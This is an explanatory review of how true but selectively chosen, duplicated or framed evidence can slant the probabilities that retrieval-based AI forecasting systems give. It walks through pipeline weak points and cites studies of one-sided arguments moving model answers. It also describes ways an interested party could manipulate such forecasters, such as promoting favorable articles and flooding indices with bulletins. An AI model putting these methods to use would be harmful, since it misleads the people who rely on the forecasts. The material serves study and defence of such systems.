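# Slanted but true evidence and its effect on AI forecasts

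## How true statements can mislead a forecasting model

Slanted but true evidence consists of true statements that lead a reader to an estimate the full available evidence would not support. It is a problem for retrieval-augmented forecasters, systems in which a language model searches for documents, reads them and returns a probability for a future event. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several of these systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Such a system gets most of its information about recent events from its searches, so someone could mislead it with fabricated evidence (a report of an invented event, figure or quotation)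 or with true statements alone.

Suppose the fictional town of Eastmere is repairing its only road bridge, and on 1 May someone asks a forecasting model whether the bridge will reopen to cars by 30 June. The press has carried six relevant reports. Three are encouraging: the contractor poured the last section of deck two weeks early, the council approved the remaining money, and the mayor said that crews were working weekends. The other three are discouraging: an inspector ordered eleven welds redone, the maker of the expansion joints moved delivery from May to mid-June, and the contractor's last four bridges all opened late. Although all six reports are accurate, a model given only the good news might answer 80%, one given only the bad news 15%, and one given everything perhaps 30%.

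### From a question to a probability

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built a forecasting pipeline in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024). In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), Lu and Zhang still treat it as representative of deployed systems. Slant can enter at nearly every step of the pipeline.

Selection begins when the system writes its search queries, before it has fetched any articles. When Halawi and colleagues asked the model for queries directly, it overlooked side issues, so they also had it break the question into sub-questions and search on each. For an election, direct queries cover polls, while the sub-questions add campaign finances and economic indicators. In Eastmere, a search for "bridge reopening" will probably return coverage of the mayor, but finding the four late bridges takes a search on the contractor's record.

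A news service then returns articles for each query, usually as a ranked list, and the system keeps those near the top. This favors prominent stories and also widely copied ones, because a story that forty sites have copied has forty chances to appear.

A model then rates each article's relevance. To save money, Halawi and colleagues showed this model only the title and first 250 words of each article. This worked well for its purpose, but it means that whether an article is kept depends on its headline and opening, and a qualification in the ninth paragraph has no effect. The relevant articles may also be one-sided, since three encouraging reports about the bridge can all get the highest rating.

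The system condenses the surviving articles into summaries because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Summarizing can cut the second half of a quotation or the comparison that gave a figure its meaning, so either the original writer or the system may have left out the missing context. In the 2024 design, the forecasting model received the fifteen most relevant summaries, most relevant first. That order is also an arrangement of the evidence, whether or not anyone intended one.

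At the forecasting step, Halawi and colleagues prompted the model to argue both sides, weigh the arguments by importance and check itself against historical base rates. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) call the usual practice "narrative aggregation", in which the agent lists what it found, weighs it in prose and gives a number without calculating it from that weighing. Framing, the presentation of the same facts with different wording, emphasis or order, can influence the forecast most here, since no rule fixes how much a "setback" should weigh against a "delay".

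Finally, the system combines several forecasts into one. Halawi and colleagues drew six forecasts and took a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which predicts whether company takeovers will complete, samples five forecasts from one shared set of documents and reports the median. Repeated sampling evens out the model's randomness, but if the documents are slanted, they skew every sample in the same direction. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found this effect with rumours built from true posts. When five runs of a model read the same posts and voted, the majority still accepted the unsupported claim more than half the time.

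Newer systems search more widely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents each choose their own searches, and a supervisor looks for disagreements among them and runs further searches to resolve them. This should help when the agents find different parts of the coverage, but if they have all found the same favorable reports, there may be no disagreement to resolve. The last step is a statistical correction that pushes forecasts away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it. Alur and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.85 that a model forecasts at 0.6. The correction cannot distinguish an overly cautious forecast from a misled one, so it would presumably enlarge the effect of slanted evidence that had already pushed the forecast past 50%.

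### Probability, odds and the Brier score

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, *p*/(1 − *p*). If a quarter of comparable bridge repairs finish on time, the probability is 0.25 and the odds are 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3. Odds are convenient because evidence acts on them by multiplication. Each report has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the event will happen than if it will not, and

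new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a repair has a 25% chance of finishing on time, and an early deck is three times as common among repairs that finish on time as among those that do not. News of an early deck then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves the odds from 1:3 to 1:1 and the probability to 50%. A model can multiply the odds by a second report's ratio only if the two reports are independent given the outcome. An article that only repeats the news about the deck adds a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, but a model that counts it as new evidence arrives at 75%. Cao and colleagues built their system partly to prevent this double counting. It starts from a calculated base probability, gives each further factor an explicit multiplier, and merges or discards factors that share a cause.

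Researchers mostly score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bridge opens in time and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the prediction-market questions in ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.116 for their model without search and 0.085 with it. That gain is large by the field's standards, which is why builders do not protect their systems by switching search off.

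However, a single Brier score cannot show whether a model's evidence was slanted. If the bridge opens on time, the model that saw only good news scores 0.04, while the model that read all six reports and said 30% scores a worse 0.49. The misled model did better by luck, so evaluators have to judge slant against the evidence that existed when the model made its forecast.

### What counts as slanted

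Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey, define an event forecast as a probability conditional on the information available before the moment of decision. A retrieval system conditions on much less than that. Call the evidence pool *E*: all the relevant true reports available at the time of the forecast. Call the displayed set *S*: the part of the pool that reaches the model, in whatever clipped or summarised form it arrives. The displayed set is slanted but true when

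- every statement in *S* is true, and
- P(event | *S*) is far from P(event | *E*).

Here P(event | *S*) means the probability a reader would reach by taking the displayed reports at face value, ignoring how they were selected. In Eastmere, the good-news set gives 80% and the pool gives 30%, a gap of 50 percentage points. How large a gap counts as "far" depends on how the forecast is used. Someone who acts only on whether a forecast is above or below 50% cares about decision flips, which are moves across that line, and may not mind a drift from 70% to 85%.

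The definition applies to the set as a whole, regardless of intent. The report about the deck is sound by itself and misleads only when the set leaves out the welds and the joints.

The full pool of relevant reports is an idealisation. Nobody can list every one, because some are behind paywalls or in languages the search did not cover, and "relevant" has no sharp boundary. Even with a complete list, competent readers would disagree about the probability it supports. In practice, a forecast has to be compared with a stand-in, such as the same model's forecast from a larger or deliberately balanced set of articles. A prediction-market price is another candidate, since it reflects what many traders have read, but it is also imperfect. On the ForecastBench market questions, the price alone scored 0.096, a little worse than the 0.085 that Alur and colleagues' system reached without seeing any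 prices. A small gap between a forecast and the stand-in is therefore weak evidence of slant, though a gap of 50 points is harder to attribute to flaws in the stand-in.

### Lies, half-truths and paltering

A lie is ordinarily a false statement that the speaker knows to be false. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out something that would change its meaning. Paltering is the active use of true statements, including half-truths, to create a false impression. In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers, a behavioural scientist at Harvard, stressed that the palterer "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion".

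*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, in negotiation. In its standard example, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems, and the car has failed to start twice in the past year. Answering "This car has never had problems" would be a lie. A palterer instead says, truthfully, that the car drives very smoothly and started last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. The paper also distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, in which the seller says nothing while the buyer goes on believing something false.

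People seem more comfortable paltering, or misleading with true statements, than lying. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21% said they lied outright. In an online experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a car and chose between an honest reply and a misleading one, with a one-dollar bonus if the sale went through. The misleading reply was chosen by 71% when it was a palter and 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie had an 80% chance of securing the sale and the palter only 60%.

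The experiment most relevant to forecasting measured what listeners came to believe. Eighty students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a trained buyer who secretly planned to develop the land commercially, a use that made it far more valuable. When asked about the plan, the buyer told the truth, lied that the use would be residential, or paltered with the true statement "We have only ever developed residential property before."

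| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter and the lie did not differ significantly on either measure. Before the researchers revealed the plan, the sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards they rated the palterers' honesty at 3.0 on a seven-point scale and the liars' at 2.3, against 6.0 for the truthful buyers. In a later experiment, people who imagined having paltered judged themselves less harshly than people who imagined being the target judged them. Among 98 pairs who bargained online, 15% of those whose buyer was told to palter failed to reach a deal, against 2% of those whose buyer was told to be honest.

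One co-author, Francesca Gino, was later accused of manipulating data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who handled the data for each study in this paper, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for the survey of executives, and the fourth does not know. The belief and price results do not depend on that survey.

These results depend on 80 students and one script. A news reader's position also differs from that of a seller who has asked a direct question and expects the reply to answer it. Still, the experiment shows that a true sentence can move a belief about as far as a false one, at least in people. Hu and colleagues draw on the paltering research in their work on language models, where they use "lying with truth" to mean selecting and arranging true statements to mislead.

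### Where the slant comes from

In news retrieval, the closest equivalent to a palterer is an interested party who writes new articles from true facts. Eastmere's contractor, for example, might issue a bulletin for every milestone and none about the welds. Such material can easily enter a search index. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that the commercial indices forecasters search include paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets alongside the major publishers. The bulletins add articles to the pool but little new evidence, so someone who read everything would barely change their forecast. A model that reads only fifteen summaries might change its forecast if five of them came from bulletins. Articles written to address the forecasting question also have an advantage at the relevance filter. In Lu and Zhang's tests, such articles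 scored 5.8 out of 6 on average, against 3.4 for ordinary news. Those articles were fabricated, but the filter rated how well they fit the question, and true articles can also fit a question closely.

An interested party can also promote genuine articles that other people have written. An investor who wants a high forecast could help spread the story about the early deck until it outranks the one about the joints. The reporter may have been scrupulously fair, and promotion doesn't change the wording, so even a careful reader will find nothing wrong with the article.

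True evidence is often slanted even when nobody with a stake in the outcome has shaped it. Newspapers report announcements more readily than a lack of progress, and they cover dramatic developments more than the fact that such developments usually come to nothing. Lu and Zhang gave their forecasters only genuine news, and the forecasts were badly wrong on some questions where the coverage suggested the wrong answer, including one with reports of an apology letter from Zelensky to Trump and another with reports of a media deal between ESPN and the NFL. Only 15% of their 500 questions resolved "yes", but the average forecast rose from 20% with no retrieved documents to 46% with three to five. They attribute this to an optimism bias in the small open models they used, which had seven to eight billion parameters, and larger models may well resist it better. The figures don't show whether the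 models read too much into the news or the news itself makes events seem more likely than they are, and both may contribute.

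## Choosing which true reports the model sees

The simplest way to slant a forecast is to control which true reports the model sees. Nobody has to write or alter a report. The reports don't have to be strong evidence, because several weak ones that point the same way can together shift the forecast a lot.

### Four reports out of ten

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Ten true reports bear on it, independent of one another given the outcome. Each had a 60% chance of being favorable if the event will happen and a 40% chance if it will not. A favorable report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an unfavorable one 0.4/0.6 = 1/1.5. Four of the ten were favorable and six unfavorable.

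A forecaster who reads all ten multiplies the odds by 1.5 four times and divides them by 1.5 six times:

0.25 × 1.5⁴ ÷ 1.5⁶ ≈ 0.111, a probability of 10%.

A forecaster who reads only the four favorable reports never does the dividing:

0.25 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 1.266, a probability of 56%.

Selecting the reports shifted the forecast by 46 percentage points and flipped the decision, although a single favorable report would have raised the forecast only from 20% to 27%. If the model also sees one unfavorable report, the forecast drops to 46%, and a second lowers it to 36%. Someone who wants a forecast above 50% therefore has to keep out all six unfavorable reports.

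Language models seem to update in roughly this way without instruction. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, split old London criminal trials into separate pieces of evidence and gave them to models playing the court. The models' belief in the defendant's guilt rose and fell with the strength of the evidence. Where the pieces were roughly independent, these beliefs correlated moderately with the answers from Bayes' rule for the larger models and more weakly for the smaller ones. A model given the four favorable reports would probably move well above 20%, though not necessarily to 56%. Every court in this study eventually saw all the evidence, so the results don't show whether a model notices when some is missing.

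### Four retellings of one event

The calculation assumed that the four favorable reports were independent. If they instead came from four outlets describing the same event, only the first should move the forecast, to 27%, but a model that counts all four separately would still reach 56%.

The full evidence pool now supports a lower forecast too. One favorable event and six unfavorable reports give odds of 0.25 × 1.5 ÷ 1.5⁶ ≈ 0.033, or a probability of about 3%. Hiding the unfavorable reports raises the forecast from 3% to 27%, and counting the one event four times raises it to 56%. The same double counting distorts the forecast much less when the model sees all the reports, raising it only from 3% to 10%.

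Real retellings usually fall somewhere between a copy and an independent report. A second journalist may have phoned the contractor to confirm the story, which is worth something. The correct ratio for the second report is

P(second report | first report, event) ÷ P(second report | first report, no event).

A word-for-word copy has a ratio of 1. If each of the three later reports had a ratio of 1.1, the four together would support a probability of 33%. A model can have difficulty telling a rewritten press release from a separately confirmed story because the two texts can look much alike.

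### What the missing reports imply

A forecaster who knows about the selection can sometimes correct for it. Suppose they know that ten reports exist and that the sender has shared every favorable one. The six missing reports must then be unfavorable, so the forecaster divides the odds by 1.5 six times and gets a probability of 10%, the same as if they had read all ten.

This only works if they know how many reports exist. The table gives the correct forecast for different total numbers of reports when someone sees the same four favorable ones.

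| Relevant reports in existence | Missing reports | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 56% |
| 5 | 1 | 46% |
| 6 | 2 | 36% |
| 8 | 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 6 | 10% |
| 12 | 8 | 5% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.2% |

A forecaster who is unsure of the total number of reports can average over the possibilities. If totals of four and ten seemed equally likely beforehand, the forecaster should put about 83% on ten after seeing four favorable reports, because a set of ten is much more likely to contain four favorable reports than a set of four is. The averaged forecast is then 18%, well below 33%, the midpoint of the forecasts for a total of four (56%) and a total of ten (10%).

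The forecaster also needs to know how the sender chose the reports. If the sender picked four of the ten at random and all four were favorable, the missing reports are not evidence either way, and the forecast should be 56%. An intermediate case is a sender who had room for only four reports and chose favorable ones. The forecaster then learns that at least four of the ten were favorable. The chance of that is 95% if the event will happen and 62% if it will not, which gives a ratio of about 1.53 and a forecast of 28%. Forecasting pipelines that pass on a fixed number of summaries have this limit, so a report missing from one is weaker evidence than a report withheld by a sender with unlimited space.

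The same four articles can therefore justify 56%, 28% or 10%, and their text doesn't show which is right. In news retrieval, the total number of articles and the rule used to select them are usually both unknown. Even without a sender, an agent's own searches or reliance on English-language coverage of a foreign war can produce a one-sided selection.

### Why a missing report can be bad news

Economists have studied a case in which the audience can always undo the selection. The argument dates back to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, and *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives the standard conclusion that the sender voluntarily reveals everything.

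Suppose each seller has a certificate grading their product from 1 to 5, with all grades equally likely. Sellers can show the certificate or hide it but cannot forge it, and buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If every seller hid the certificate, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing theirs. Buyers would then know that a hidden grade is 1, 2 or 3, and expect a 2. Sellers with a 3 would then gain by showing theirs, which would lower the expected hidden grade to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would follow. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by showing the certificate, so buyers would treat a hidden certificate as a 1. Economists call this process unraveling.

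By this argument, readers should treat the contractor's silence about the welds on the Eastmere bridge as a bad sign. They know that inspectors check welds, and the contractor would have announced a clean inspection.

Unraveling fails when a seller may have no certificate. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) cites a 1985 paper by Dye for the point that silence becomes ambiguous if evidence is sometimes unavailable. Suppose half of all sellers never had their product graded. Buyers cannot tell these sellers from those hiding a 1 or a 2, so they expect a product without a certificate to be worth about 2.6, the average across all products in the two groups. A seller with a 3 still shows the certificate, but a seller with a 2 is better off hiding it.

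Missing news is even more ambiguous. If a model finds no article about the welds, the inspector may have found no fault, no reporter may have asked, or the article may exist but have ranked twentieth in the search results.

### How often readers make the inference

People often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavorable, even when they have everything they need to do so. In the sender-receiver game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what the senders had left out. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected to gain more from withholding information withheld more.

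In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants exactly how a computer chose what to show them. The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had guessed, added some from the other side if there were fewer than three, and hid the rest. Someone who had guessed "above" could therefore work out that every hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, which average 70.

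In one round, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives an average of 110, while ignoring them gives 130. Their median answer was 120. A control group saw 70 in place of each hidden number, and its median answer was 110. Both groups had the same information, so difficulty with the arithmetic does not explain the first group's higher answer.

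About 60% of participants mostly either got the answer right or ignored the hidden numbers completely. Among those who answered consistently from round to round, the figure was 87%. Neglect was as common when the computer hid numbers at random, so that there was no bias to correct. Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers never came to mind. A reminder on the screen cut the neglect by about half, but feedback on six earlier estimates made no visible difference. The feedback result is slightly hard to reconcile with the finding by Jin and colleagues, though they may have given more feedback.

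Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players could learn from others' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid bad projects and so leave few failures to learn from.

Evidence on language models is thinner. Mahmud and colleagues ran tournaments in which models played a game based on job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. One model knows a set of facts and writes a message that can leave some of them out. A second model can pay to check a limited number of claims, and then estimates all the facts, including any the message omitted. They measure "pessimism" as how far below the average the second model sets its estimates of the omitted facts. In their insurance example, the second model noticed the omission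 but still misjudged the claim. It marked the claim down for missing risk factors but also took the omission as a sign of severe complaints, and ended up too generous. The best persuaders were often poor at judging other models' messages.

These models had a list of the facts the sender could have mentioned. A model that searches the news has no such list, so its task is harder than the one many people failed.

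### A propagandist who shares only real results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the selective sharing of evidence over a long period while honest evidence also circulates. Its example is the tobacco industry, whose research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favorable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954.

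In the simulation, scientists compare an established treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. The scientists know only that the new treatment's success rate is either 55% or 45%. In each round, those who favor the new treatment try it on a number of patients. All the scientists then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbors' results. Policy makers do no research. On average, they start out believing there is a 25% chance that the new treatment is better, and they update on results from the scientists they follow. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends all the policy makers only those that favor the old treatment.

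The numbers are close to those in the ten-report example. A ten-patient study with six successes favors the new treatment by a likelihood ratio of (0.55/0.45)² ≈ 1.49, and one with four successes has a ratio of 1/1.49. By chance, about 26% of ten-patient studies of the better treatment will show fewer than five successes, so the propagandist has plenty of studies to choose from.

For many settings of the model, the scientists became more than 99% sure that the new treatment was better while the policy makers became nearly certain that it was worse. Weatherall and colleagues describe two opposing effects on a policy maker's belief in the new treatment. On average, the scientists' results multiply that belief by a factor above 1 each round, and the propagandist's selection multiplies it by a factor below 1. If the product of the two factors is below 1, further research makes the policy makers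 more wrong, so a long scientific debate helps the propagandist.

Larger studies and larger effects leave the propagandist fewer misleading studies to select from. With a hundred patients per study instead of ten, about 13% of studies would mislead, and with a thousand patients, fewer than one in a thousand would. If the new treatment worked 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-patient studies would mislead. Policy makers who follow more scientists are also harder to deceive.

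Adding scientists, however, often leaves policy makers more misled if each one still follows the same number of scientists. Each policy maker reads no more honest research than before, while the propagandist has more results to forward that favor its position by chance. A forecasting model that reads fifteen summaries is in a similar position, because heavy coverage of an event gives an interested party more true and favorable articles to promote without increasing the number of summaries the model reads.

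Policy makers in the simulation could receive the same study twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues reran the simulation without this double counting. The propagandist was less effective, especially against policy makers who followed many scientists, but the overall pattern remained.

They also considered a propagandist who runs honest studies and publishes only the favorable ones. The propagandist's best strategy was to make each study as small as possible. With a thousand patients, the propagandist can run a thousand one-patient studies and publish the roughly 450 in which the new treatment failed. A single study of all the patients would almost certainly have shown that the treatment worked. A contractor who issues a separate bulletin for each milestone does something similar.

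A journalist who tries to be fair can cause a milder version of the problem. When policy makers got all their information from a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, they were slower to accept the better treatment. Reporting the same number of results for each side misrepresents a pool in which one side has more. In the ten-report example, two favorable and two unfavorable reports cancel out and leave the forecast at 20%, although the full pool supports 10%.

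The policy makers in the model do not consider why the propagandist sends them only failures. More suspicious readers would presumably do better, but the experiments above suggest that many people would not be suspicious enough.

### Language models given one side

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested the effect on language models directly. The study used 132 arguments on 30 disputed historical, political and religious topics. Each argument was a single plain sentence supporting one side. Five models answered a question on each topic 50 times, with and without the arguments, and each model's majority answer counted as its position.

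The table shows the number of topics, out of 30, on which each model gave the answer the arguments supported. In these runs, the arguments appeared together in one paragraph, the format most like a set of retrieved summaries.

| Model | "Yes": without → with arguments | "I agree": without → with arguments |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 → 18 | 1 → 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 → 13 | 1 → 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 → 12 | 1 → 5 |
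| Mistral 7B | 0 → 3 | 1 → 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 → 13 | 0 → 3 |

The effect is large, but most positions did not change to the side the arguments supported. It varies a lot with the wording of the question. Mistral 7B moved on 3 topics when asked for a yes or no and on 16 when asked whether it agreed. The number of arguments, which ranged from three to seven, had no consistent relationship with their success. If the models had been adding up evidence as in the ten-report example, longer lists should have tended to work better, although the topics also differed in other ways.

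The arguments produced almost no change in one format, in which the question stated the view and asked the model to confirm it with a yes or no. No model moved to "yes" on any topic. This is weak evidence of resistance, because the models had also given neutral answers to all 30 questions without any arguments. The format itself may have made them unlikely to give a one-word confirmation. When the same kind of question asked for "I agree" or "I disagree", the arguments again shifted the models' answers.

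To test whether a model would agree with any list of assertions, whatever their subject, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from other questions. For Llama 3.3 70B the whole gain disappeared, so the content of the arguments must have mattered. The result for Mistral 7B is less clear. Its 17 agreements did not fall when the replacements came from another topic of the same class, such as a different political question, and fell back to 1 only when they came from a different class. The general tenor of the arguments may partly explain this model's agreement.

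Cisneros-Velarde checked by hand that the arguments contained no false information, which makes this the closest of these tests to slanted but true evidence. Cisneros-Velarde acknowledges that some arguments could still be doubtful, but accepts this because the study is about one-sidedness. The models' answers are also opinions on disputed matters, and a switch from "no" to "yes" doesn't give a probability.

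*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) used longer, human-written arguments and varied the balance between the sides. It took 107 contentious American issues from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopedia Britannica, with 517 arguments for and 498 against. A model saw no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one mix or an equal mix. The study tested five models on all the issues and four more on the ten most divisive. It ran each combination 90 times, with six neutral wordings of the question and the arguments in random order.

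When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly between favoring and opposing the removal of historic statues. With only arguments for removal, it favored removal every time, and with only arguments against, it opposed removal 97% of the time. When the arguments were three to one for removal, it favored removal 93% of the time, and when they were three to one against, it opposed removal 59% of the time.

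A single dissenting argument could also undo most of the effect. When given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative view of the law in every run. Adding one argument in favor cut the share of negative runs to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single opposing argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

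These swings aren't directly comparable to the much smaller drop from 56% to 46% that one unfavorable report caused in the ten-report example, because the benchmark counts how often a model picks a side rather than what probability it gives. A model that leans slightly one way may pick that side nearly every time, so a small change in its leaning could reverse almost all its answers. A probability forecast could have moved much less.

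The headline cases are also not typical. Without any arguments, 39% of the model-issue combinations were already at least 95% on one side, and every model tested on the full set had issues where one-sided arguments did not move it. Occasionally the arguments backfired. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 points more favorable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one. The arguments came with citations, but their accuracy depends on ProCon's sourcing, and many express values that nobody could verify as true or false.

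The RAGuard benchmark uses questions that do have right answers. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and 16,331 related documents from Reddit. They asked eight models to judge each statement true or false, and warned them in the prompts that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong.

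| Model | No documents | Five retrieved documents | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

The last column overstates the danger because of how Zeng and colleagues chose the documents. They showed GPT-4 each document on its own and labelled it misleading if GPT-4 then judged the statement wrongly. Documents that had misled one model were likely to mislead others, and only 11% of the collection was labelled misleading. The middle column is closer to ordinary use, and the loss there ranged from under one percentage point to twelve. Reading more was not a safeguard, since the share of statements for which a search returned at least one misleading document rose from 21% with one document to 45% with five.

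Filtering for relevance did not help either. Zeng and colleagues tried Corrective RAG, which scores each document's relevance and searches the web when the scores are low. Llama 2 was right 50.6% of the time with no documents and 37.2% with this method. On a sample of 64 statements, two people with little knowledge of politics became more accurate when they read the documents, and two experts stayed about as accurate as before. Four people are too few for a general comparison with models.

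RAGuard is a weaker test of slanted but true evidence than its design might suggest. Zeng and colleagues write that the misleading documents rarely contain explicit falsehoods and mislead through framing and omission, but they also call the collection naturally occurring misinformation, and they did not verify the posts. Some of the damage may therefore come from factual errors. The task also differs from forecasting because models judge statements that candidates had already made, and they may have learned the answers in training. On a question about next month's events, a model has to rely more on what it retrieves.

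## One-sided quotations, headlines and wording

Even when a search returns a fair mix of reports, each report can be one-sided. Its writer chooses whom to quote, what to put in the headline and which words to use for each fact. These choices can slant the report without making any statement in it false.

### Quotations carry claims that nobody has checked

The sentence "The analyst said a default is likely" is true if the analyst said so, even if a default is unlikely. A recording of the interview would confirm only that the analyst said it.

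A one-sided quotation is still evidence, but its likelihood ratio depends on who is speaking. Suppose an airline has a 10% chance of defaulting this year. One analyst warns of default for 60% of the companies that go on to default and 15% of those that don't, so this analyst's warning has a ratio of 4 and raises the probability to 31%. Another analyst warns about every company every year, so that warning has a ratio of 1 and should leave the probability at 10%. An article can quote either analyst in the same words, and it usually doesn't give the analyst's record.

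Suppose ten analysts follow the airline. Three put the chance of default at 70%, 65% and 60%. The other seven say 20%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The average is 29%, and most think a default is unlikely. An article that quotes only the first three gives the impression that analysts expect a default, with an average estimate of 65%. Every quotation is accurate, and even the headline "Analysts expect airline to default" is arguably true, because three analysts do expect it.

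Quoting one analyst from each side can also mislead. If the article quotes the analysts who said 65% and 15%, the midpoint is 40%, which is still too high. The writer could add that seven of the ten think a default is unlikely, but readers may not make full use of the count. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a table showing exactly how many experts took each side. The experts were film critics or economists, depending on the experiment. Some participants also read one comment from each side and knew how Koehler had picked the comments. In their ratings, they distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts largely agreed and those that divided the experts. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy.

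Koehler suggests several possible reasons. People may fail to discount a comment for how it was selected, two opposing comments may make opinion seem evenly split, or the conflict may make people less certain. These experiments measured people's impressions of expert opinion, and a language model might use the table better than people did.

### The same information as fact and as hearsay

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether language models give less weight to information when it comes as a report. Each item paired a short everyday scene, taken from an image caption, with a statement about it. An extra sentence made the statement either more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. The models estimated the probability of the statement without the extra sentence and, in a separate call, with it.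 The prompt introduced the extra sentence either as a fact ("Here is something else you learned") or as a report ("Someone said that").

The October 2026 study tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. When the prompt stated the information as fact, the probabilities moved in the expected direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points across configurations. The reported wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear reduction. The table shows some of the configurations, including these two.

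| Model | Movement when stated as fact | Reduction when reported | Share of movement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 points | 5.4 points | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 4.1 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 7.1 | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | −0.6 | 103% |

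In all 15 models, an anonymous report kept at least 63% of the average effect of a stated fact. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest proportional discount. The dataset can't show whether the remaining effect is too large, because it gives only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, not how far. Jhang also tested only one reported wording, which used the very weak attribution "someone". Models might discount a named analyst less.

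Sometimes the reported wording moved a model's estimate in the wrong direction. In all seven configurations for which Jhang compares the rates, wrong-way movements were more common with reports than with stated facts. They rose from 7.9% to 12.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2 7B. In one scene with college football players on game day, the extra claim was that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated this as fact, but raised it to 100% when "someone" said it. In another scene, the extra claim was that a child with a backpack was running away from home. Five models gave probabilities of 0% to 5% when this was stated as fact and 60% to 85% when it was reported.

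In these cases the models seem to have rejected hearsay that didn't fit the scene. Jhang offers two other explanations for the general pattern. In everyday speech, "someone said" can hint that the speaker has doubts. The phrase may also lead a model to reason about the conversation instead of what was said. Some of the wrong-way movements are probably noise, since such movements also occurred with stated facts, and many were ten points or less.

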